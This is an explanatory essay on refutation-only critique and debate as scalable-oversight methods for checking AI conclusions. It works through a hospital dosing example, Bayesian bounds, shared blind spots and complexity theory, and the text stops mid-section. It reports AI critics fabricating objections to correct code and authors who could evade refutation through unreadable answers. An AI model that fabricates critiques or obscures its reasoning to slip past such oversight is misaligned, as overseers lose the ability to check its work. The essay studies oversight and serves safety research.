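# Whether refutation-only critique of AI reasoning can establish that a conclusion is safe

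## What is refutation-only critique, and when is a conclusion safe?

Refutation-only critique is a method for deciding whether to accept an AI system's conclusion. Critics search the system's reasoning for flaws, and a human overseer, or a model the overseer trusts, checks the flaws they report. The overseer rejects the conclusion if any reported flaw turns out to be real and accepts it otherwise. No one ever shows that the conclusion is correct. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors could not do or fully check themselves.

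The author is the AI (or person) that puts forward a conclusion and the reasoning for it. The critic is the AI (or person) that searches that reasoning for flaws. The judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether a reported flaw is real and whether to accept the conclusion. A refutation is a specific flaw or counterexample that, if real, would be enough to reject the conclusion or the argument for it. These names vary, and "verifier" means the critic in some papers and the judge in others.

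### The procedure

Suppose a hospital uses a program to calculate drug doses from a patient's weight, age and kidney function. The hospital asks an AI to change the program. The AI returns new code and concludes that the changed program never issues a dose above the limit. It reasons that before reaching a nurse, every dose passes through a function that lowers it to the limit if it is higher. Refutation-only critique would proceed as follows.

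1. The author, here the AI, hands over the code, the conclusion and the reasoning.
2. The critics study them and report specific flaws. "The unit handling looks fragile" is too vague to count. A usable report gives a case: for a newborn whose weight a nurse entered as 7 pounds, the program calculates a dose for 7 kilograms, more than double the right one.
3. The judge checks each report on its own, in this instance by entering the newborn's record and reading off the dose.
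4. If even one report holds up, the judge rejects the conclusion. If none does, or if the critics reported nothing, the judge accepts it, and the conclusion has survived critique.

The AI's conclusion covers every possible input, so one bad input is enough to refute it. If the program distinguishes 2,000 weights, 100 ages, 150 levels of kidney function and 50 drugs, it has 1.5 billion possible inputs. A thousand successful tests would cover fewer than one in a million of them, which does not prove the conclusion. A good critic picks its cases better than chance would, by reading the code and testing the places where such programs usually go wrong, but when it reports no bad input, it may still have missed one.

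Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, formally defined the procedure to rank AI models on mathematics that people can no longer reliably grade. A critic must support each complaint with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that certifies the error and that the judge can check from a short excerpt of the answer. The judge works within a fixed budget and returns a verdict of upheld, rejected or unresolved. If the judge never upholds an invalid witness, an upheld witness of error means that the answer is wrong. If no critic produces one, "we know only that the answer survived scrutiny, not that it is correct".

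Some of Marro and colleagues' rules matter outside benchmarks. A critic can also win by showing that an answer omits or fails to explain a step the judge needs. Without this rule, an author could avoid refutation by writing an unreadable answer. Marro and colleagues discard cases that the judge cannot resolve. That is reasonable when ranking models, but a hospital has to decide whether to install the code. If it installs the code while a complaint is unresolved, it is assuming the author is right.

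The judge has to check the reports because critics raise false alarms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found critics that fabricated objections to correct solutions of programming-contest problems. In 65 to 85% of those fabrications, the critic traced the code incorrectly and then rationalised the result. A judge who runs the code would not be misled by these errors. Koren (2026), an economist, describes the same problem in *Theorist Toolbox*. He had one model (Claude Opus 4.8) propose results about a grading scheme and another (OpenAI's Codex) attack them, and he treated every finding as a lead to check. He found that valid objections came with a concrete counterexample or identified a specific step that did not follow, while false alarms tended to be quarrels over convention or demands for needless generality. Three of the claims he had at first believed did not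 survive. Codex found a small, explicit counterexample to one of them, which was supposed to hold in every case but holds only on average.

### Origin and rationale

The method descends from a proposal that Irving, Christiano and Amodei made at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They sorted tasks by what a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. Still harder tasks have answers whose flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. For these tasks, Irving and his colleagues imagined training a system to point out flaws as well as give answers.

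An objection to an AI's answer can itself be wrong. "AI safety via debate" gives an example in which one AI recommends a holiday in Bali, its opponent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at the objection would have wrongly upheld it. The paper therefore proposes debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a judge who is weaker than they are. Refutation-only critique is narrower than debate because the critics need not defend a rival answer, and the judge accepts or rejects one conclusion instead of picking a winner.

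Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They illustrated the idea with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if a second copy of the program plays against it to the end of the game, the novice can count the score. Language models were then too weak for a test in words, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, so the researchers ran one with images. Two agents argued over which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a simple classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, against 59.4% when the pixels were random. Unlike the statements in a written critique, though, the revealed pixels could not be false.

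A few years later, also at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts, reasoning that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. They reported the results in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). For part of the study, people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Readers working alone found the flaw 27% of the time. Readers who also saw eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time, so they still missed more than half of the flaws.

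Refutation-only critique appeals to overseers because the judge's job can stay small while the author's work grows. Marro and colleagues compare certifying a 50-page proof with checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before. They also tried weak models as judges. GPT-3.5, the worst of their eight models at answering the questions, ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did. Rankings can agree even when single verdicts are wrong, because the errors can cancel out, but the result suggests that judging a narrow complaint takes much less skill than answering the question.

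The Jacobian conjecture is an extreme case from mathematics. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) states it as the claim that every polynomial map with a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant has a polynomial inverse. (The determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point.) The conjecture had been open since 1939. In July 2026, Levant Alpöge of Anthropic posted a three-dimensional map, constructed by an AI model, whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place. So the map has no inverse, and the conjecture is false.

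Finding that map was very hard. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that a generic map of its kind would have to satisfy 1,329 equations with only 360 adjustable quantities, so brute force was very unlikely to have found it. A reader can, however, check the map entirely by hand, as *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) notes, and Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that a computer check was complete by the next morning. The same episode is a warning against treating a failure to find a counterexample as proof, because nobody had produced a valid one for 87 years and the conjecture was false all along. How much such a record should count depends on how likely the searchers were to find a counterexample if one existed.

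Not every error has a compact witness. Marro and colleagues restrict their method to domains where wrong answers usually have one, and caution against extending it to ethical reasoning or policy analysis. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe long arguments, even in technical subjects, with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

### Proofs and scores as alternatives

Positive verification is a check that shows a claim is correct, as opposed to a search for flaws that finds none. A computer could verify the dosing program by brute force, running all 1.5 billion inputs. If none yields an excessive dose, the conclusion is proved. But brute force quickly becomes impractical as a program takes more information into account. If the dosing program also uses the patient's last three doses, each with a thousand possible values, the number of inputs rises a billionfold, and at a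 million inputs a second the run would take more than 47,000 years. The hospital would then need a mathematical proof about the code.

Computers can check such proofs. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude wrote a proof of that theorem in about eleven days, with no step left unproved and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A smaller case in *The Refutation Gap* (2026) is closer to the hospital's problem. The claim was that a certain computation needs at least eight logic gates and that eight are enough. The researchers showed that eight are enough by proving that an eight-gate program gives the right output on every possible input. They also proved that no seven-gate program can do the computation, since a failed search for one would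 have left the question open. An independent checker confirmed this second proof in 0.24 seconds.

A proof covers only the statement that somebody wrote down. A dosing program that always gave a dose of zero would provably never exceed the limit, but it would leave every patient untreated. The paper with the eight-gate proof had a similar gap, because it certified the individual results but not the code that added them up. An adversarial audit of the draft found double counting that had inflated one total by 20%, and correcting it removed a trend that the draft had presented as a central finding. Critique can be used where nobody has a formal statement to prove, which is most cases, but it gives weaker assurance there.

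The overseer could also ask a model for a score instead of using critics. Saunders and colleagues trained their models both to write critiques and to estimate the probability that an answer contained a flaw. A judge given a score of 0.9 has nothing to check and can use the number only by trusting the model, whereas a judge can test a specific flaw without trusting whoever reported it. However, a procedure that admits only specific flaws loses some of what the model knows. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' critiques were catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and they concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into a critique. A critic that reports no flaw may therefore still have some grounds for rating the answer badly.

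### What "established" can mean

Someone who says critique has established a conclusion may mean that the conclusion is true, that the argument for it is sound, or that the conclusion is safe to act on. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

The dosing conclusion is true if no input produces a dose above the limit, regardless of the arguments made about it. An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so a sound argument always has a true conclusion. An unsound argument can have one too. Suppose emergency orders bypass the function that caps doses at the limit. A critic who points this out has refuted the AI's reasoning, which depended on every dose passing through that function. But if emergency orders only carry fixed doses below the limit, the program still never exceeds it.

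An example from economics is Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, reports that Axiom Math put the argument into Lean and found that it relied on an assumption Aumann had stated but never proved. The theorem is true, and Axiom has now proved it, but the published argument had a gap for half a century.

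AI models may often reach correct conclusions through flawed arguments. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), an AI critic examined 195 model-written solutions that had all reached the correct answer, and it marked the reasoning in 181 of them as refuted. The researchers had selected these solutions for audit, so the figure does not show how often models reason badly. The critic may also have been too harsh, since about 12% of its refutations depended on facts about the diagram that the text did not fully settle, though human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. A judge who rejected every conclusion with a refuted argument would have rejected 181 correct answers. That can be the right policy when nobody has other grounds for believing the answer, but rejection then means that the answer has not been shown to be correct, not that it is false.

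Whether a conclusion is safe to act on depends on the stakes as well. Here it means that the probability of error times the harm an error would do is below a stated threshold:

p × h < t

In the hospital, p is the probability that the new code can issue an overdose, given everything the judge has learned, including that the critics found nothing. Suppose that such a bug would injure ten patients before anyone noticed, and that the hospital tolerates an expected 0.001 injuries from the change. Then p has to be below 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a pharmacist rechecks every dose and stops 99 out of 100 overdoses. A bug would then injure 0.1 patients on average, so p only has to be below 1 in 100, even though the code and the criticism it survived are the same.

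This standard is easier to meet than proof, because a conclusion that was safe to act on may still turn out to be false. It also requires a value for p, which acceptance alone does not provide. Koren's practical advice is to match the amount of checking to how bad it would be to be wrong, which is the same inequality without the numbers.

Sometimes the conclusion being criticised is that an AI system is safe. An error may then cause very great harm, which lowers the tolerable p towards zero, and it is much harder to tell whether a single bad input refutes "safe" than whether it refutes "never above the limit". Developers can present such a conclusion in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is an attempt to build one on AIs that criticise each other. The system whose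 safety is in doubt may also have written the argument, or be closely related to its critics.

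## What does it show when a claim survives criticism?

Philosophers of science have argued about the value of failed refutations for most of a century. Karl Popper made them central to his account of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). The claim that all swans are white covers every swan, past and future, so no number of white swans can prove it, but a single black one disproves it. Scientists therefore cannot verify a law of nature, but they can derive risky predictions from it and try to refute them.

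Popper called a theory "corroborated" when it had survived severe attempts to refute it. He meant this as a report on past performance and denied that it makes the theory probable. He argued that a law covering infinitely many cases has a probability of zero both before and after the tests. Scientists also prize bold theories, which claim more and are therefore less likely to be true.

On this account, the hospital learns that critics tried and failed to refute the dosing conclusion, but it learns nothing about p, the probability of a bug. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that anyone who acts on a theory needs a reason to expect its future predictions to hold, and that a report of past tests gives none. Popper answered that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory because nothing better is available. That answer suits a choice between rival theories, but the hospital can also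 keep using its old program. Popper's argument for zero probability does not apply here either. The number of possible inputs is finite (1.5 billion), so the conclusion can have a probability above zero, and tests can raise it.

Refutation is also less conclusive than the swan example suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a theory yields predictions only together with other assumptions, for instance about the instruments. When a prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge in 1951, and it is now called the Duhem-Quine thesis. Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept Newton's theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. They explained Mercury's deviation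 the same way but never found the planet, because this time the error was in Newton's theory.

The judge in the hospital faces the same problem on a small scale. Entering the newborn's record and seeing a double dose refutes the conclusion only if the test machine runs the new code and the real system would accept a weight in pounds. Mistakes about such things produce false refutations and can also produce false passes, since a test machine that still runs the old code can't reveal a bug in the new code. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a counterexample like the one to the Jacobian conjecture depends on little beyond arithmetic.

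### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, kept Popper's emphasis on severe tests but held that passing one can support a claim. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she required that the result fit the claim and that the test have had a high probability of producing a worse fit if the claim were false. If the claim would have passed the test whether or not it was true, Mayo counts the pass as no evidence.

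Suppose one critic skims the dosing code for a minute, and another checks it with a method that found 96 of 100 bugs planted in similar programs. Neither reports a bug. Only the second result supports the conclusion, because only the second critic would probably have found a bug if there were one.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make the same demand of a person reviewing an AI's claim. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. Their example is a conference schedule that an AI says is free of conflicts. If the organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. That may be a weak test. With 200 requirements and one conflict, the organiser would need about 600 random checks for a 95%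 chance of finding it, three times as many as checking every requirement once.

Other claims have a structure that makes random checks far more powerful. Zhang and colleagues cite Freivalds' test, which checks whether two large matrices (tables of numbers) multiply to give a third. The verifier multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which is much less work than redoing the multiplication, and compares the results. If the claimed product is wrong anywhere, the two sides differ at least half the time, so a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent checks. Repeated failure to refute the product comes close to proving it correct, but there is no comparable guarantee when an AI critic reads code and finds no error.

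Each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail. In any round, there is some chance that an honest AI answers adequately and the person checks the answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the AI's true claim gets through with a probability at least equal to the product of these chances across all rounds. If the chance is 98% per round, the guarantee after 20 rounds is only 67%. They also looked at simulated reviews in which one language model questioned another about difficult science questions. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

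A test that is severe for one kind of error may be weak for another. A critic that catches 96% of planted unit errors may be very bad at catching bugs that appear only when two nurses place orders at the same time. Severity also doesn't give the hospital a value for p. Mayo rejects assigning probabilities to hypotheses, and her Bayesian opponents reply that a severe test can still mislead someone who ignores how likely the claim was to be false before the test.

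### The probability that a flaw remains

Bayes' theorem combines the strength of the test with that starting point. Let q be the share of conclusions that are flawed before anyone criticises them. Let d be the detection rate, the share of flawed conclusions that the critique process rejects, and f the false refutation rate, the share of sound conclusions that it wrongly rejects. Then

P(flaw | accepted) = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

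If 100 of 1,000 conclusions are flawed, a critic who catches 80% of flawed conclusions and never refutes a sound one will stop 80 of them. The other 20 survive along with the 900 sound conclusions, so the chance that a surviving conclusion is flawed is 20 in 920, or about 2.2%, down from 10% before criticism.

The result depends heavily on q. If half of all conclusions are flawed, one that the same critic fails to refute still has a 17% chance of being flawed. If nine in ten are flawed, as can happen when AI systems attempt open mathematical problems, the chance is 64%. The result also depends on how often the critic rejects sound conclusions. If a critic rejects 80% of flawed conclusions and 80% of sound ones, a conclusion it accepts is as likely to be flawed as it was before the critique. A detection rate alone is therefore little help in judging whether an accepted conclusion is sound.

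More critics help if they miss different flaws. When three critics each miss a fifth of the flaws independently, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of them, and the chance that an accepted conclusion is flawed drops to 0.09%. But critics may have a shared blind spot, a kind of flaw that every available critic misses. Suppose that 5% of flaws are of this kind, while each critic still catches 80% of flaws overall. The chance that an accepted conclusion is flawed then falls much more slowly:

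| Silent critics | If misses are independent | If 5% of flaws are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 0.81% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.59% |
| 10 | about 0.000001% | 0.55% |

With the blind spot, the risk never falls below about 0.55%, however many critics there are, because 5 of every 1,000 conclusions have a flaw that none of them can see, and these 5 always survive alongside the 900 sound ones. The first row of the table is the same in both columns, so measuring one critic, however carefully, would not tell the hospital which column applies. The hospital would have to learn whether critics miss the same flaws, and there is evidence that AI critics often do.

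The hospital's two thresholds fall on either side of this floor. With a pharmacist rechecking every dose, p had to be below 1 in 100, and two critics who raised no objection would be enough even with the blind spot. Without the pharmacist, p had to be below 1 in 10,000. Five such critics would be enough if their misses were independent, but even a thousand would not be if they shared the blind spot. The hospital would then need a different kind of check, such as a proof or a critic whose failures have different causes.

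### Trials without failure

The hospital could avoid guessing at q and d by running the program on many realistic cases and counting failures. If the program fails on a fraction r of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure support a rate below 0.3%. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million such trials, which is about four years of prescriptions at 2,000 doses a day.

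The bound holds only if the trials are drawn at random from the cases the program will handle in use. It also applies only to the failure rate, so even three million trials without a failure would not prove that the program *never* exceeds the limit.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the extreme version of this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Requirements for flight-critical aircraft software allowed about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That is more than 114,000 years, so nobody can observe such a rate by testing. They also used a Bayesian calculation to find how much confidence a period without failure provides. For someone who begins with no information about the failure rate, a system that has run without failing has only an even chance of running for the same length of time again. They concluded that testing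 could justify belief in ultra-high reliability only for someone who already had strong grounds for that belief. They considered other sources of confidence, including experience with similar systems and formal proof, and judged that none of them was sufficient to make up the difference.

A critic can do better than random testing. A bug that affects one dose in a million might be obvious to anyone who reads the right line of code, so a good critic may have a high chance of finding a fault that rarely causes a failure. This is the best reason to hope that critique can give assurance where testing cannot.

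But someone then has to show that the critics are that good, and the bound applies to that demonstration too. If 10% of conclusions are flawed, the critics together must miss fewer than about 0.09% of flaws to get p below 1 in 10,000. To show this at 95% confidence, the hospital would have to give them about 3,300 flawed programs and see them catch every one. Those flaws would also have to resemble the ones that AI authors make, and people planting bugs can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

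### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For 27 years, computer scientists relied on a claim whose main support was that nobody had refuted it. The claim, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause involves at most three variables. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps, and Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method can be fundamentally better. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states ETH as the claim that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, even with an extra factor that is polynomial in the length of the formula.

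Researchers used ETH to show that other problems are hard. They proved that a fast algorithm for some problem, such as colouring a map-like network with three colours, could be turned into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. If ETH is true, the fast colouring algorithm cannot exist. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of such results at "hundreds if not thousands". Anthropic estimated more than 800 papers, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that one researcher, Daniel Lokshtanov, said about 50 of his own papers were affected.

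On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm, found by AI, that refutes ETH. For 3-SAT both run in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c, however small, the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Both companies also published proofs in Lean.

The best argument that ETH's long survival was evidence of its truth comes from the many results conditional on it. Each one created another way to refute ETH, since a sufficiently fast algorithm for colouring, or for any of many other problems, would have done so. People working on quite different questions were in effect testing the hypothesis for decades, and none of them refuted it.

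Most of that work, however, had little chance of exposing the error. Researchers had cut the time for 3-SAT from 2^n to about 2^(0.39n), but lowering the constant in the exponent could not count against ETH, which requires only that 2^(cn) time be out of reach for some positive c. Running programs on every formula anyone could ever write down would not have exposed the error either. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large formulas must be before the new method overtakes the best older ones. For counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover is at about 2^420 clauses, down from 2^33858 before his improvements. The observable universe contains around 2^266 atoms.

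How hard critics looked is also uncertain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The papers that assumed ETH may have added to this effect, since a proof that a fast algorithm would violate ETH is a reason to stop searching for one. AI critics can be discouraged in the same way. Willison (2026) quotes the prompts Anthropic's researchers used to get a model to search for weaknesses in encryption schemes, and one includes the complaint that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". If a critic assumed there was nothing to find, its failure to find a flaw is very weak evidence that the claim is correct.

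How much a claim's survival shows depends on how likely researchers were to refute it if it were false. Suppose someone in 1999 gave ETH a 50% chance of being true. If researchers had a 90% chance of refuting a false ETH by 2026, its survival until then would have cut the probability that it was false to 9%. If they had only a 10% chance, that probability would still have been 47%. Anyone who treated ETH as nearly certain because it had survived was assuming that the chance of refutation was close to 90%, which nobody had measured. Experts disagreed about ETH. Ryan Williams of MIT, a longstanding public sceptic, felt vindicated by the refutation, while Paturi was surprised, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

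Williams had also helped refute an argument on the other side. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, rejected a published proof that the general satisfiability problem needs exponential time, because the proof made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. People who trusted ETH had made a similar inference, generalizing from the algorithms that had been tried to all possible algorithms.

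Other long-standing conjectures were refuted at about the same time. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) describe three hypotheses that researchers had used to prove hardness results. One is a stronger relative of ETH and was refuted along with it. The others concern finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero (3SUM) and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Aaronson (2026) reports that algorithms based on an idea from an Anthropic model refuted both of these earlier in October, after about half a century. A cautious researcher could reasonably have trusted a result that any one of the three was enough to prove, if their chances of being false were independent. But all three were false, and the people who had failed to refute them belonged largely to one community with much the same training and methods, so they seem to have shared a blind spot.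 A conjecture's poor reputation could also mislead. In the same month, an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson notes many experts had doubted.

The AI systems were a new kind of critic, and that may have mattered more than the extra hours they spent searching. According to GeekWeek, the two companies' models reached their refutations of ETH on the same day, 16 October. Nobody had succeeded in the previous 27 years, so the timing suggests that the flaw had suddenly become findable. It is also a reason to be cautious about treating models from different companies as independent critics, since systems that make the same discoveries at the same time may also miss the same things.

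ETH's survival was better evidence for weaker claims. It suggested that no usable algorithm of this speed was within easy reach, which is still true, and that 3-SAT is roughly as hard as ETH implied. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with Stearns and Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). SH excludes only algorithms whose exponent is smaller by a fixed power, such as n^0.99 in place of n, and the new algorithms do not save that much. Brunner and colleagues prove that many of the old hardness results carry over from ETH to SH with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, though some finer distinctions disappear. For example, ETH ruled out a 2^O(k) algorithm for finding k mutually connected points, one in each row of a k-by-k grid, but SH does not.

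This retreat did little harm because most people who relied on ETH could use a slightly weaker claim. Whether the hospital could also accept a weaker claim depends on the bug. A program that exceeds the limit by 1% may be nearly as good as one that never exceeds it, but a program that gives one newborn in a thousand a double dose is not.

SH has never been proved, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if it fails. It has stood for 36 years, nine years longer than ETH did, but for most of that time the people testing it were the same ones who failed to refute ETH. A few months of determined search by the models that refuted ETH would test it more severely.

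## Could a perfect critic's failure to refute amount to proof?

In theory it could, if the critic were certain to find and report any flaw. Its detection rate d would then be 1, so the term q(1 − d) in the formula for the chance of a remaining flaw would be zero. Any conclusion the critic accepted would have no flaw, even if nine in ten of the author's conclusions were flawed.

The dosing conclusion suits such a critic because it has the form "for every input x, the dose for x is at or below the limit". If it is false, the dose for some x exceeds the limit, and the critic can report that x in 31 binary digits, which are enough to identify any one of 1.5 billion inputs. Adding the patient's last three doses to the input makes it hopeless to check every case, but a counterexample only grows from 31 digits to 61, so the judge's work hardly changes.

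NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short witness that a judge can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In co-NP, the "no" answers have such witnesses. "Does the program always respect the limit?" is a co-NP question because one input that breaks the limit proves the answer is "no".

### Claims that need a reply

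Some claims cannot be refuted by a single counterexample. One example is the claim that some x in {1, 2, 3} makes xy at most 3 for every y in {1, 2, 3}. Pointing out that 2 × 2 = 4 rules out only x = 2, and the claim's author may have a better x. The two sides can settle the claim with a game in which the author picks x, the critic sees it and picks y, and the judge checks whether their product is at most 3.

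| | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x = 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x = 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

When the author plays x = 1, no reply takes the product above 3, so the claim is true. If the claim were "at most 2" instead, the critic could answer every x with y = 3, making the product 3, 6 or 9, so the claim would be false.

A winning strategy wins every play of the game, whatever the other player does. At most one player can have one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* explains, since otherwise both could use theirs and both would win. In this game, one player must have a winning strategy, because either some x survives every y and the author can choose it, or the critic has a winning reply to each x. The claim is therefore true exactly when the author has a winning strategy.

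A single play shows less than that. An author who defends the true claim with x = 2 will lose to y = 2. A critic who answers x = 1 with y = 1 will fail to refute the false claim, because the product is only 1. So it is safe to rely on the result of one play only if the loser played perfectly, meaning the critic if the claim is accepted and the author if it is rejected.

More turns allow more complicated claims. The hospital might want to know whether every patient has a daily schedule that keeps the doses under the limit, regardless of the order in which the nurses give the other medicines. The critic names a patient, the author proposes a schedule, the critic names an order, and the judge checks that one combination. The Exponential Time Hypothesis also has this structure. The author picks a constant c, and the critic must answer with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about 2^(cn) steps.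 Until October 2026, the author could always win by picking a c so small that no known algorithm was fast enough.

Strict refutation-only critique allows only two moves, the author's reasoning and the critic's report. For claims that need more moves, the author must answer the report and the critic must reply, as in debate.

### How far the game reaches

Irving and colleagues worked out which problems a judge limited to polynomial time could settle if both debaters played perfectly.

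| What the judge sees besides the question | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | P (solvable in polynomial time) |
| The author's x | NP |
| The author's x and the critic's reply y | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many alternating moves | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and counting the items in collections far too large to list.

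Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100. An author who claims 26 must also say how many are below 50 and how many are between 50 and 99. Those two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and the critic points to it. The author then splits that range in the same way. After at most seven rounds, the author must defend a claim about a single number, such as "91 is prime", and the judge only has to divide 91 by 7. Nobody could count all the primes below a number with hundreds of digits, but the dispute would still take only about a thousand rounds.

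The same trick works for any computation with limited memory. If a computer's entire state fits in 100 bits, it has about 10^30 possible states, so it either finishes within that many steps or repeats itself forever. To defend a claim about the final state, the author states what the halfway state was, the critic says which half contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After 100 rounds they are arguing about one step, which the judge can check. Conversely, a computer can determine who wins any debate of polynomial length by trying every sequence of moves one at a time and reusing the same memory. Debate can therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

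*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics behind AI debate to work on "alternating" computers by Chandra and colleagues (1981). *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that a judge can also verify any computation in PSPACE without a critic, by questioning a single untrusted prover. The judge asks random questions, much as in Freivalds' test for matrix products, and ends up nearly certain. But those protocols turn the computation into algebra, which is not possible in general when some of the steps consist of a person's judgement. Debate does not need the algebra, which is a good reason to use a critic for the tasks that overseers care about.

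### How little the judge has to read

A hundred rounds of debate could still be a lot for a person to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must look at to reach the right verdict. Their main tool is cross-examination. Suppose the disputed answer comes from a circuit of 1,048,576 logic gates, each combining two bits into one. The author writes down the output of every gate. If the final answer is wrong, at least one gate's output does not follow from its inputs, and the critic gives the address of such a gate. The judge reads the 20-bit address, the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

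The same method shortens other debates, because the judge's final check is itself a computation that the author can write out and the critic can challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question. Their proof allows the judge some fixed advice that depends only on n. This bound is close to the least possible. If a judge reads k bits and chooses each based on the previous ones, there are only about 2^k positions the judge could read. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be prepared to read at least 20 bits.

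Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, regardless of how complex the problem is. Their general theorem is a little weaker, since O(log n) allows any constant multiple of log n. If the judge's final check took n³ gates, the method would require 63 bits for a million-bit question. That is still very few, but bits are a poor measure of human effort. A typed character takes eight bits, so 23 bits is less than three characters, and a person would need to know what those characters referred to.

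In an earlier paper, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that if the debaters encode their statements suitably, a judge can read a constant number of randomly chosen bits, however long the debate is, and work out with near certainty who won. This is compatible with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result because Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, not those read from the question. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues count both, a judge who samples at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log n − 3 bits.

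All of this reduces only the judge's work. In the circuit example, the author has to write down more than a million values, and the critic has to find the wrong one.

### One honest party

Cryptographers have built systems on the same principle. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client with a weak computer who pays several companies to run a long program. The client accepts the answer if all the companies return the same one, and acts as referee if two disagree.

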